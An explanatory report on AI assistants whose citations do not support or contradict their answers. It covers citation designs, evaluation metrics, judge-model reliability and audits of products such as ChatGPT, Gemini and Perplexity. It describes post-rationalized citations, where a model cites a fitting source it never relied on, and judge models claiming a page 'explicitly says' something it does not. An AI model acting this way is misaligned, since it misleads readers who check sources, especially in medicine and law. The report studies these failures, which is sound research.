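# When a model's cited sources contradict the answer it gives

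## What does it mean for a cited source to contradict an answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often attach citations to their answers. A citation here is a marker or link that follows a statement and leads to a document, and readers assume that the document supports the statement. Sometimes the document does not address the point, or its contents are incompatible with the statement. These mismatches matter to people who use sources to check answers, especially in medicine and law. They also raise the question of how the assistant produced its answer, because a citation appears to show where an answer came from, and an answer that conflicts with its own source seems to have come from somewhere else.

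Suppose that someone asks an assistant when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The assistant searches the web and finds a page with these two sentences: "Workers joined the halves of the arch in August 1930. The bridge opened in March 1932." It answers that the bridge opened in 1930, and it cites the page. Here the source contradicts the answer. Small changes to the case produce the other relations:

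| Year in the answer | Content of the cited page | Relation | Is the answer true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1932 | The bridge opened in March 1932 | supported | yes |
| 1930 | The bridge opened in March 1932 | contradicted | no |
| 1932 | The arch spans 503 metres; no opening date | silent | yes |
| 1923 | The bridge opened in 1923 (the page is wrong) | supported | no |
| 1932 | The bridge opened in 1923 (the page is wrong) | contradicted | yes |

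The last two columns vary independently. An assistant that copies a wrong date from a travel page has cited its source correctly but given a wrong answer. If it gives the right date and cites the same page, the answer is correct but the source contradicts it. So a contradiction between an answer and its source shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

The table leaves out sources that do not exist, because there is nothing to compare the answer with. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish invented references from both wrong answers and wrong citations, and note that invented ones are relatively easy to spot. Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search, often produced broken links and made-up titles. Software can rule this error out. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, offers developers a feature for citing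 documents that they supply, and its documentation page, *Citations*, says that the feature provides "valid pointers to the provided documents". This means that the cited passage exists, but the passage can still contradict the claim.

### Claims and their sources

A claim is one checkable statement in an answer, usually a sentence or part of one. A sentence can contain more than one claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about Barack Obama in 2010 that calls him both the American president and the father of two children. A source may support one of these claims and not mention the other. A citation marker can also follow a fragment, as in an answer reproduced by Wallat and colleagues where one follows the single word "tallest". A checker then has to restore the full claim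 that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Checkers also need to consider dates. A page from 2015 and an answer from today can name different presidents of the same country without contradicting each other, so Worledge and colleagues treat the time of asking as part of the question.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, sort citations into "attributable", "extrapolatory" and "contradictory", which match supported, silent and contradicted. They contrast this scheme with an earlier one that graded support as full, partial or none. On a scale like that, silent and contradicting sources both count as "none", so contradictions can't be counted separately. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) adds a fourth category, "partially supportive", and defines contradictory evidence as evidence that implies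 a different answer. That definition works for a question with one right answer, such as an opening date, but less well for "name a river in Germany", where a page about the Elbe implies a different answer from "the Rhine" without contradicting it.

A citation is unsupported if its source either doesn't address the claim or contradicts it. Citation correctness means that the cited source supports the claim, regardless of how the model came to make it. Some writers call this property "faithfulness", which can cause confusion because that word is more useful for a separate idea.

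### How assistants attach citations

Most assistants that cite sources rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, describe it as two coupled parts: a retriever, which finds relevant documents in a collection, and a generator, usually a large language model, which drafts an answer with those documents in its input. The model also draws on what it learned in training, called its parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. An unaided model, one that answers without searching or receiving documents, has only this memory. A model in a RAG system also has the retrieved documents, which can contradict its memory. If the model's memory holds 1930 for the bridge and the page gives 1932, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

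RAG alone produces an answer without references. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that a developer has to add a mechanism that links the text to its sources. They counted 126 approaches that use outside documents and 25 that rely on parametric memory. In 58% of the 126, the system fetches documents before the model writes. In 20% the user supplies them, in 18% the system looks for evidence after the model has written, and in 4% the model decides while writing when to search. The count stops in February 2025 and covers research papers, so it is a poor guide to the mix in today's products.

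Some systems choose citations after the answer is written. In the simplest design, the model writes an answer from memory and the system then searches for documents that match it. In a variant, the model writes with retrieved documents in its context but doesn't cite them, and a second, separate search picks the citations. Wallat and colleagues call both designs unfaithful by design, because the citation records what a later search found and has no connection to how the model produced the answer. A citation chosen this way could contradict the answer. For example, a search for "Sydney Harbour Bridge opened 1930" may well return the page about the arch, which contains all of those words.

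Alternatively, the model can write citations as it writes the answer, because its developers trained it to or a prompt instructs it to. Anthropic's feature works this way. The system splits the documents into sentences, the model outputs citations in a standard format along with its text, and software converts them into page numbers or character positions and extracts the cited passage. Because the same process writes both the claim and the citation, the citation can reflect what the model used, but it doesn't have to. Van Dort and Heuss call it "a critical, unverified assumption" that the cited document had a real causal influence on the statement.

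A more constrained design chooses the evidence before writing the answer. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a model selects short spans from the documents, groups them into clusters that each fit one sentence, and then writes each sentence from the next cluster and the sentences already written. The selected spans become the citations. Of the designs that produce citations as part of answering, this one gives the strongest reason to think the citations show what the model used, but it doesn't prove that they do. In the version that works by prompting, the model still sees the text around the highlighted spans and can draw on its parametric memory. It can also misread a span it selected.

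Their results support this. When Google's Gemini model answered long-form questions, an automated judge rated 49.8% of its sentences as supported if it cited whole documents inline, and 78.7% if it chose its evidence first. For summaries of several documents, the figure fell from 88.7% to 79.5%. Part of that drop may be because the citations were much shorter, which left less text in which to find support. They averaged about 93 tokens (word fragments) per sentence, compared with 844 for whole documents.

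A citation added after the answer is complete can still be evidence that the model used the source. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another family of after-the-fact methods, which trace sources by analysing the model's internal signals, such as its hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) or its attention patterns (how strongly it weights each part of the input). These methods examine the computation that produced the answer, whereas a second retrieval step examines only the wording. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the method of analysis is.

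The choice of design depends on what a developer wants from a citation. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared inline citation with citation after drafting, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Human annotators found every claim backed by its cited source in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% with inline ones. The paper recommends adding citations afterwards as the default for high-stakes uses. It measures citation correctness, and a dedicated search is a sensible way to find a supporting document. That may be enough for a reader who only wants to check the claim, but it doesn't show how the assistant reached the claim, which is the concern of Wallat and colleagues.

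### When a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues define citation faithfulness by three conditions. A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if:

- the document was among those that the model had retrieved as context;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document causally affected the statement.

The second condition is citation correctness, so a faithful citation is always correct. A correct one need not be faithful. They illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?", the answer "Berlin", and four possible citations:

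- The model takes the answer from a document which states that Berlin is the capital, and cites that document. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model cites a document that it used in producing the answer, but the document does not contain the statement.
- The model already has "Berlin" in its parametric memory, finds a document that agrees, and cites it. The citation is correct and unfaithful.
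- The citation is simply incorrect, for example because it leads to a document about Berlin's nightlife that happens to contain the name.

A reader cannot tell the first case from the third, since the answer and the marker are identical. The third is an example of post-rationalization, in which the model answers without relying on the documents and then cites one that seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues found signs of this in a commercial model trained for RAG. They also apply the term to the nightlife citation when the model already had the answer and only matched the name. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses the term only for correct citations. The wider sense is the useful one for contradictions, because a model that chooses sources by their wording can cite one that contradicts its answer.

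This definition has an awkward result when a source contradicts a claim. The source does not support the claim, so the citation fails the second condition and counts as unfaithful whatever the model did. Suppose the model in the bridge example read the page and mistook the date of the arch for the date of the opening. The page then caused the answer, and the citation points to where the error arose. Wallat and colleagues informally describe faithfulness as whether the citation accurately depicts the model's reasoning process, and this citation fits that description well. Under the formal definition, however, it is unfaithful, as is the second Berlin citation.

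This is a reasonable tradeoff for their purpose. They were looking for citations that pass a check for support and still mislead, and in those only the causal condition is in doubt. But it means that calling a contradicted citation "unfaithful" adds no information, and the label is not evidence that the model ignored the page. We can only ask whether it did if we treat support and cause as separate conditions.

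### Evidence for a claim and causes of a claim

Worledge and colleagues noticed that two research communities used "attribution" for different things. People who work on citations meant finding a source that backs an output, which Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution. People who study training data meant finding the source that led the model to produce the output, which they call contributive attribution. They define each type by a function that scores a claim against a source.

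A corroborative function returns 1 if the source backs the claim and 0 if it does not. "Backs" can mean that the source contains the same words, that the claim paraphrases it, or that the claim logically follows from it. The score does not depend on which model gave the answer.

A contributive function scores from 0 to 1 how much a source mattered to one particular model, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the source. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the same model trained without a certain document would answer "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed to the claim. If it would answer "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute, because the content is unchanged.

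Worledge and colleagues first restrict contributive attribution to training documents. In an appendix, they extend it to documents in the model's input by asking what the model would have answered without the document. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this comparison and uses an example to show why the distinction between contributive and corroborative attribution matters. When a model misinterprets a fact in its input and makes a false statement, a contributive method finds the misread fact, while a corroborative method may find no source because nothing supports the statement.

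With the two properties separated, a citation can fall into any of six positions:

| | The source helped cause the claim | The source played no part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | faithful citation | correct citation, post-rationalized |
| Silent | the model inferred more than the source contains | the source merely resembles the answer |
| Contradicted | the model misread the source | the claim came from elsewhere, such as parametric memory, and the citation does not fit it |

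The two cases in the bottom row look the same to a reader. Someone who opens the page about the bridge and finds 1932 learns that the answer is unsupported, but cannot tell from the page whether the model misread it or never relied on it.

"Helped cause" is less definite than it sounds. If a model has the right date in memory and also reads it on the page, it would probably give the same answer without the page, so comparing its answers with and without the page assigns the page little or no contribution. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) shows this problem in existing attribution methods. In one example, a passage correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. The passage supports the answer but may get a low score because the model already knew the fact. A low score can therefore mean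 that the passage was irrelevant or that it was redundant. This ambiguity is worst when the source and the model's memory agree, and in those cases a reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong.

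## How is the fit between an answer and its sources measured?

Most citation evaluations measure only citation correctness, not what caused the model to make a claim. This requires only the answer and its sources, so people without access to the model can do it. The evaluator splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citations, fetches the text of the cited sources, and judges whether that text supports the claim.

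The choices made at each step can change the result. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates the whole procedure and treats every sentence as one claim. *WebCiteS* (2024), a benchmark built on Chinese web search results, has a model split each sentence into smaller claims and checks each claim against every source document. Splitting sentences shows which part of a sentence lacks support, but the model can make mistakes when it splits them.

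Checking every pair takes a lot of work when sentences have many citations. At TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, research groups run their systems on the same questions. Its 2024 track on RAG allowed up to 20 cited passages per sentence, but Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, only had the resources to check the first one. Long sources are also harder to check. ALCE cuts its sources into passages of 100 words, whereas an assistant that searches the web may cite a whole page, and the relevant sentence could be anywhere on it.

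People can judge whether a source supports an answer, but this is slow, and *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* cites a cost of about a dollar per example. Many evaluators therefore use an entailment judge, a model that decides whether a passage supports a claim. ALCE's judge is a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Thakur and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. Their prompt suggests a test that human readers can also use, which is to ask whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the statement.

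### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall measures how much of an answer its citations back up. Citation precision measures how many of the citations contribute to that. Let φ(text, claim) be the judge's output, which is 1 if the text entails the claim and 0 otherwise. ALCE then defines the two scores as follows:

- A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, sentence) = 1. Otherwise its recall is 0. The recall of the answer is the average over its sentences.
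- A citation is irrelevant if φ(its passage alone, sentence) = 0 and φ(the sentence's other cited passages, sentence) = 1. That is, it doesn't support the sentence by itself, and the other citations support the sentence without it.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0. The precision of the answer is the average over its citations.

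Here is an invented answer of four sentences with five citations, to pages A to E:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930. | A: it opened in March 1932 | 0 | A: 0 |
| It carries cars and trains. | B: cars cross it; C: trains cross it | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| Its arch spans 503 metres. | D: the arch spans 503 metres; E: how workers paint the bridge | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
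| It is the best-known landmark in the city. | none | 0 | – |

The recall is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 50%, and the precision is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 60%. Pages B and C both count because the sentence needs both. Page E is irrelevant because page D is enough.

If we replace page A with another page about paint, the new source neither supports nor contradicts the first sentence, but the scores are still 50% and 60%. Deleting the citation would also leave the recall at 50%. So a reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether any source contradicted the answer.

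The formulas also handle a contradicting page badly when it is cited alongside a supporting one. Suppose a sentence gives the year as 1932 and cites one page with 1932 and another with 1923. The judge reads both pages joined together. If it outputs 1, the page with 1923 counts as irrelevant, and the conflict isn't recorded. If it outputs 0, both citations get zero, including the one that supports the sentence.

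Thakur and colleagues use a graded version, in which full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. This scale has no label for contradiction either, and the instructions for human judges define "no support" as a passage that is "completely irrelevant". *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* lists nine datasets for evaluating citations, including its own, and six of them also lack a label for contradiction. This does little harm when ranking systems by how well they cite, which was ALCE's purpose, but it means that most published scores don't measure how often sources contradict answers.

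A system can also get high scores by copying. Gao and colleagues found that a system scores almost perfectly on both measures if it returns the top search result as its answer and cites that result. ALCE therefore also scores answers for fluency and correctness.

### Schemes that record contradictions separately

AttrScore, the evaluation framework from *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, uses the three labels from the previous section: supported, silent and contradicted. Real contradictions are scarce, so its developers made some by altering existing questions and answers. For a question about which apostle had a thorn in his side, the correct answer is Paul, as a Wikipedia article confirms. They created a contradiction either by changing the answer to Philip or by changing the article to name John. They also labelled 242 real examples from New Bing, Microsoft's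 AI search engine at the time.

The four-label benchmark in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* is much larger, with about 161,000 examples. Its developers built it from a knowledge graph, a database of links between things, such as a film and its director. To produce a contradicting source, they replaced the answer in the graph with something else of the same type. To produce a partly supporting one, they deleted one of the facts needed to reach the answer. ChatGPT then turned the altered facts into prose. This method makes examples easy to produce, but the labels aren't always convincing. In one example, the answer states that George Pal directed a production called Puppetoons, and the source states that Arnold Leibovit directed *The Puppetoon Movie*. The benchmark labels this pair contradictory, although both statements could be true.

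AttrScore and the four-label benchmark assign exactly one label to each pair. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), a study of summaries done mostly in 2023, asked annotators separately how far the source sentences support the summary sentence and whether they contain anything that refutes it. In an example from its guidelines, a summary reports the arrest of 17 Chinese nationals with 274 protected turtles in Malaysian waters. Two source sentences fully support this, but another reports that a court jailed 13 Chinese fishermen for poaching nearly 80 turtles. The guidelines mark the summary as both fully supported and refuted.

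Asking two questions seems right for long pages, which can support a claim in one paragraph and contradict it in another. But the turtle example shows that B and colleagues use "refute" loosely. The 13 fishermen were part of a different arrest, so the sentence about them is compatible with the summary and counts as "silent" in this report's terms. B and colleagues counted refutations in 5.6% to 14.4% of annotations of machine-written summaries, depending on the dataset and summarization method. These figures probably overstate the rate of real contradictions. They also don't describe a model's own citations, because a separate matching program chose the source sentences.

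### How reliable are the judges?

Early results looked good for judges that only had to recognize support. Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's judge with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They got 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Average scores agreed more closely. On one set of questions, people gave ChatGPT's answers a recall of 74.7% and the judge gave them 75.3%. When the system wrote four answers and kept the one that the judge scored highest, people gave 79.3% and the judge gave 83.9%. The gap widened because selecting answers by the judge's score also favors those it mistakenly scores too high.

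*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* found that judges were much worse at identifying contradictions than at applying the other labels. It reports F1 scores, which combine how many cases of a label the judge finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. On the New Bing examples, GPT-4 scored 87 for supported claims and 90 for sources that neither supported nor contradicted the claim, but only 45 for contradictions. The judges most often labeled contradicting sources as supporting. In one case the answer gave an average salary of $131,930 and the source gave $132,147. GPT-4 accepted the difference, while the human label was "contradictory". That case is arguable, but missing small differences in numbers, dates and other details accounted for 30.6% of GPT-4's mistakes, and confusing relations such as "equal" and "approximately equal" accounted for another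 13.9%.

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven datasets and reduced the task to two labels, supported or not, with equal numbers of each. After fine-tuning (extra training on labelled examples), GPT-3.5 reached about 80% macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two-thirds of the errors they analysed came from overlooking details or failing to draw a simple inference.

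Training on artificial contradictions helps less than it first appears to. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, fine-tuned judges scored above 90 for contradictions on the benchmark's own test questions. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 60 on the benchmark, and 68 with a few examples in its prompt. But one of the fine-tuned judges, based on the open model Vicuna 13B, scored 30 for contradictions on 215 hand-labelled examples from ALCE, perhaps because it had learned to recognize how the benchmark produces contradictions.

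More recent results are mixed, even for the simpler question of support. Thakur and colleagues collected about 11,000 human judgments of TREC submissions. When people worked from scratch, they chose the same one of three labels as GPT-4o in 56% of cases. When they could see GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%. The 72% isn't good evidence of accuracy, because the two conditions used different questions and seeing the label may have swayed people. GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs in the from-scratch condition, compared with 35% for the human judges. Rankings of whole systems differed less between GPT-4o and the human judges, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79.

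When GPT-4o and a human judge disagree about whether a source supports a claim, the human may be the one who is wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed. On pairs from the from-scratch condition, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. Some human judges had missed statements in the middle of a passage, and others seemed to mark claims as supported because they knew them to be true. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o more than the new human judge did, but this is limited evidence that GPT-4o was right, since two models can share the same habits. Both models chose "partial support" for about half of these pairs, while the new human judge chose "full support" for half.

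A newer model used as a judge can still disagree with people. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, used GPT-5.4 to score how well the retrieved text supported each answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores were nearly identical, at 1.67 for the model and 1.63 for people, but only because their differences cancelled out. The two often disagreed about individual answers, and kappa was only 0.40.

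The most demanding recent test comes from law. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed some to point to an unrelated case or to the wrong page of the right case. Fourteen model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether the cited text supported the proposition. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong-page citations in opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

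In one missed case, a passage quotes a court as holding that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation leads to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something to that effect. Verma found that GPT-5 invented support in this way for roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A judge's explanation can therefore misreport the source, and someone who reads only the explanation will miss the error. When a prompt told models to check the cited page more strictly, they caught 7 to 36 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but they also flagged 1 to 25 points more of the valid citations.

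These error rates matter for any statistic that a judge produces. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 legal citations lead to the wrong page, and apply Verma's results for court opinions:

| Judge | Wrong pages flagged (of 100) | Valid citations flagged (of 900) | Measured error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 60 | 118 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 37 | 7% |

The true rate is 10% in both rows. An evaluator can correct for this with a hand-labelled sample. If the judge flags a share *r* of the bad citations and a share *f* of the good ones, then

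true error rate = (measured error rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

For GPT-5.4 this gives (0.178 − 0.131) / (0.598 − 0.131), or about 10%. The correction works only if the sample resembles the material it is applied to. The same model caught 60% of wrong pages in opinions and 82% in briefs, so *r* from one kind of document would give the wrong estimate for the other.

As of 2026, models are good at detecting when a source is off topic, but much less reliable at detecting when it is on topic but doesn't support the claim. How well current models recognize contradictions is less clear. Most of Verma's wrong pages don't address the proposition, and neither Thakur and colleagues nor *Unjamming Deferrals* recorded contradictions separately. The contradiction scores above come from GPT-4o and older models, and newer ones may well do better.

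### What distorts the scores

Judge models often receive less of a source than people do. Li and colleagues traced 26.8% of the errors they analysed to this difference. Human annotators had read the whole web page, but the model received only the extract they had copied from it. If an extract from the page about the bridge ended before the opening date, a claim that the full page contradicts would be neither supported nor contradicted by the extract. Cutting text can also create conflicts. Some of the social media posts and news excerpts in B and colleagues' data were cut off, and annotators marked a few garbled fragments as refutations.

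Pages also change after the assistant has answered. ALCE avoids this problem for its Wikipedia questions by using a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, but someone evaluating a live product may find different text when they open the link a week later. The source in the salary example was a job site's running average over the past 12 months, so the assistant may have correctly reported an earlier value. B and colleagues found a related problem in news, where a summary and a source sentence conflicted because they described different points in time. Saving the text that the assistant received would prevent the problem of changing pages, but not conflicts between texts that describe different times.

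Many sentences make sense only when read with the one before. An answer in the TREC data contains the sentence "This relationship inspired her song 'Dear John'", about Taylor Swift and John Mayer. GPT-4o, given only that sentence and the cited passage, correctly marked the sentence as fully supported, but it could not have detected the error if the previous sentence had been about a different man. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that a judge should also consider the user's question, the surrounding answer and all the retrieved documents, and they report that their model-based scores correlate strongly with human judgments. Li and colleagues had tried adding the question and the full answer for GPT-3.5 and found no improvement, and sometimes a decline. The extra text may have interfered with the older model's judgments. Rewriting each claim so that it stands alone would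 also supply the context, but it adds a step that can go wrong.

People disagree about what counts as support, and even more about what counts as contradiction. In the summarization study, three analysts judged the same 60 pairs of summary sentences and sources on cybersecurity. One marked 16 refutations, another 3, and the third none. Cybersecurity experts did no better, marking 1, 2 and 14. Verma's three legal analysts were more consistent, all agreeing on 9 of 10 citations from opinions and 8 of 10 from briefs. Yet a kappa-type statistic for the briefs was −0.07, slightly worse than chance, because nearly all the labels were the same, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Kappa values are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different mixes of labels. The spread in the summarization study is a bigger problem for counting contradictions, because the rate ranged from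 zero to 27% depending on the annotator.

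## How often do assistants cite sources that do not support them?

Assistants that search the web often cite sources that don't fully support their answers. Auditors have found this repeatedly since 2023, at rates from about one claim in seven to two citations in three, depending on the product, the questions and the judge. Most audits don't count contradictions separately, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, counted 2 among 7,049 cited claims. It is far more common for a source not to mention part of a claim.

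### Audits of search assistants

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) provides an early baseline, using human evaluations of answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements, and 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they followed. Answers that seemed more helpful often had worse citations, probably because copying or closely paraphrasing web pages, as the engines tended to do, improved citation scores but made the answers less useful.

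In August 2025, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, ran a larger audit with a model as the judge. They put 303 questions to nine systems, including several deep research agents, which run many searches and write long cited reports. Just over half of the questions came from a debate website, and experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied the rest. The judge, GPT-5 by default, made about 80,000 yes-or-no decisions on whether a source supported a statement. The table gives the results for six of the systems:

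| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper mode | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

For the ordinary search modes of You.com, Perplexity and Bing Chat, between 40% and 68% of citations were accurate.

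These numbers are rough. On 100 test pairs, the judge's decisions correlated at only 0.62 with human labels. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, but its table gives 50.3%. Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile, because a statement with an accurate citation is supported by definition. One possible explanation is that most of its accurate citations followed statements that the judge classed as irrelevant to the question, which made up more than three-quarters of its answers.

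Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, found much better results in the second half of 2025. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on topics such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine, and asked four assistants about each one in several ways, writing some prompts as a user who wanted to check the claim and others as a user who believed it. Sources supported 86% of the factual claims in Perplexity's answers, 85% in GPT-5's, 83% in GPT-4o's and 74% in those of Qwen Chat, Alibaba's assistant. These rates were almost the same for both kinds of user.

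Two audits of GPT-5 with web search got very different results. Venkit and colleagues found that 59% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source, while Vykopal and colleagues found no support for about 15% of its claims. Both groups collected answers through the public website in the same half-year, but they asked different questions. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim in the second audit, so supporting pages were easy to find. The groups also used different judges. Vykopal and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and showed it the five passages that best matched each claim. If part of an answer had no citation, they compared it with every source in the conversation.

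Some claims in the audit were supported by the cited source, but the source itself was unreliable. When Qwen Chat cited at least one unreliable site, such sites supported around 60% of the factual claims in that answer. Such answers were rare, but checking only whether sources supported the claims would have missed the problem.

### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC audited AI assistants' news answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

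A European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study found significant sourcing problems in 31% of assistants' answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so the three others averaged about 18% without Gemini. These figures include answers that give no source, as well as those with unsupported citations. Some 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% contained a phrase such as "according to Radio France" with no link or a link to a different outlet. The EBU acknowledges that asking assistants to use a broadcaster's material may have prompted some of these phrases.

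The audit doesn't have a separate rate for contradictions, but its examples show what they look like. Several appear in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors:

- ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, a month after his death. A page that it cited had the correct information.
- Gemini listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods subject to US tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The White House page that it cited describes the tariffs as punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking, not as a charge on such goods.
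- ChatGPT attributed a quotation about the Ukraine minerals deal to Volodymyr Zelensky. The cited article attributes it to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister.

In another case from the main report, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. A BBC journalist called the error "materially unfair" to the police. All of these answers were on topic and cited a relevant page, so a reader who only glanced at the link would not have noticed anything wrong.

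The *Toolkit* classifies the pope and tariff cases as accuracy problems, while its sourcing category covers pages that don't contain the claim. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, but that figure also includes invented facts and errors that the assistant copied from an old page. For example, Copilot said NATO had 30 members, when it had 32, and cited a 2023 article that gave the old number. Contradictions therefore make up an unknown share of both the 20% and the 31%.

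Quotations are easier to judge because they can be compared word for word with the source. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. In one false quotation, Perplexity kept a similar meaning but changed a union leader's words from "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" in the BBC article to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions".

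*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested the narrower skill of identifying the news article an excerpt came from. In February 2025, researchers gave eight assistants excerpts from 200 articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The assistants answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The researchers had chosen excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of a plain Google search.

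This result measures how well assistants identify where a text came from, not how often a cited page fails to support a claim, since the assistants had no claims of their own to back up. It shows that an assistant can be given the exact words of an article and still link to the wrong place. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's links led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers.

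### Correct answers without support

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, have measured correctness and source support separately. Oumi, an AI start-up, ran one for the *New York Times* in late 2025 and repeated it in early 2026. It used GPT-5 to judge whether each Overview was correct and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited pages supported each sentence.

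The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an audit of 4,326 searches. Overviews written by Gemini 2 were correct 85% of the time, and those by Gemini 3 were correct 91% of the time. But the share of correct answers that readers couldn't verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%, a decline that measuring accuracy alone would miss.

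According to the *Times* article, reprinted in the Miami Herald, an answer failed if the linked sites "did not completely support" it, so one unsupported detail was enough for it to fail. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

In the other, more recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that pairs realistic health questions with grading rubrics written by physicians. A version of Oumi's judge, HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 claims that it could compare with cited pages. About a fifth of all statements in the Overviews were factual claims with no citation.

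HallOumi was too strict. On a sample of 100 claims, people found 67 supported and HallOumi found 54. It flagged 30 of the 33 claims that people considered unsupported, but also 16 of the 67 that they considered supported. The correction formula from the previous section then gives

true error rate = (0.529 − 16/67) / (30/33 − 16/67) ≈ 43%.

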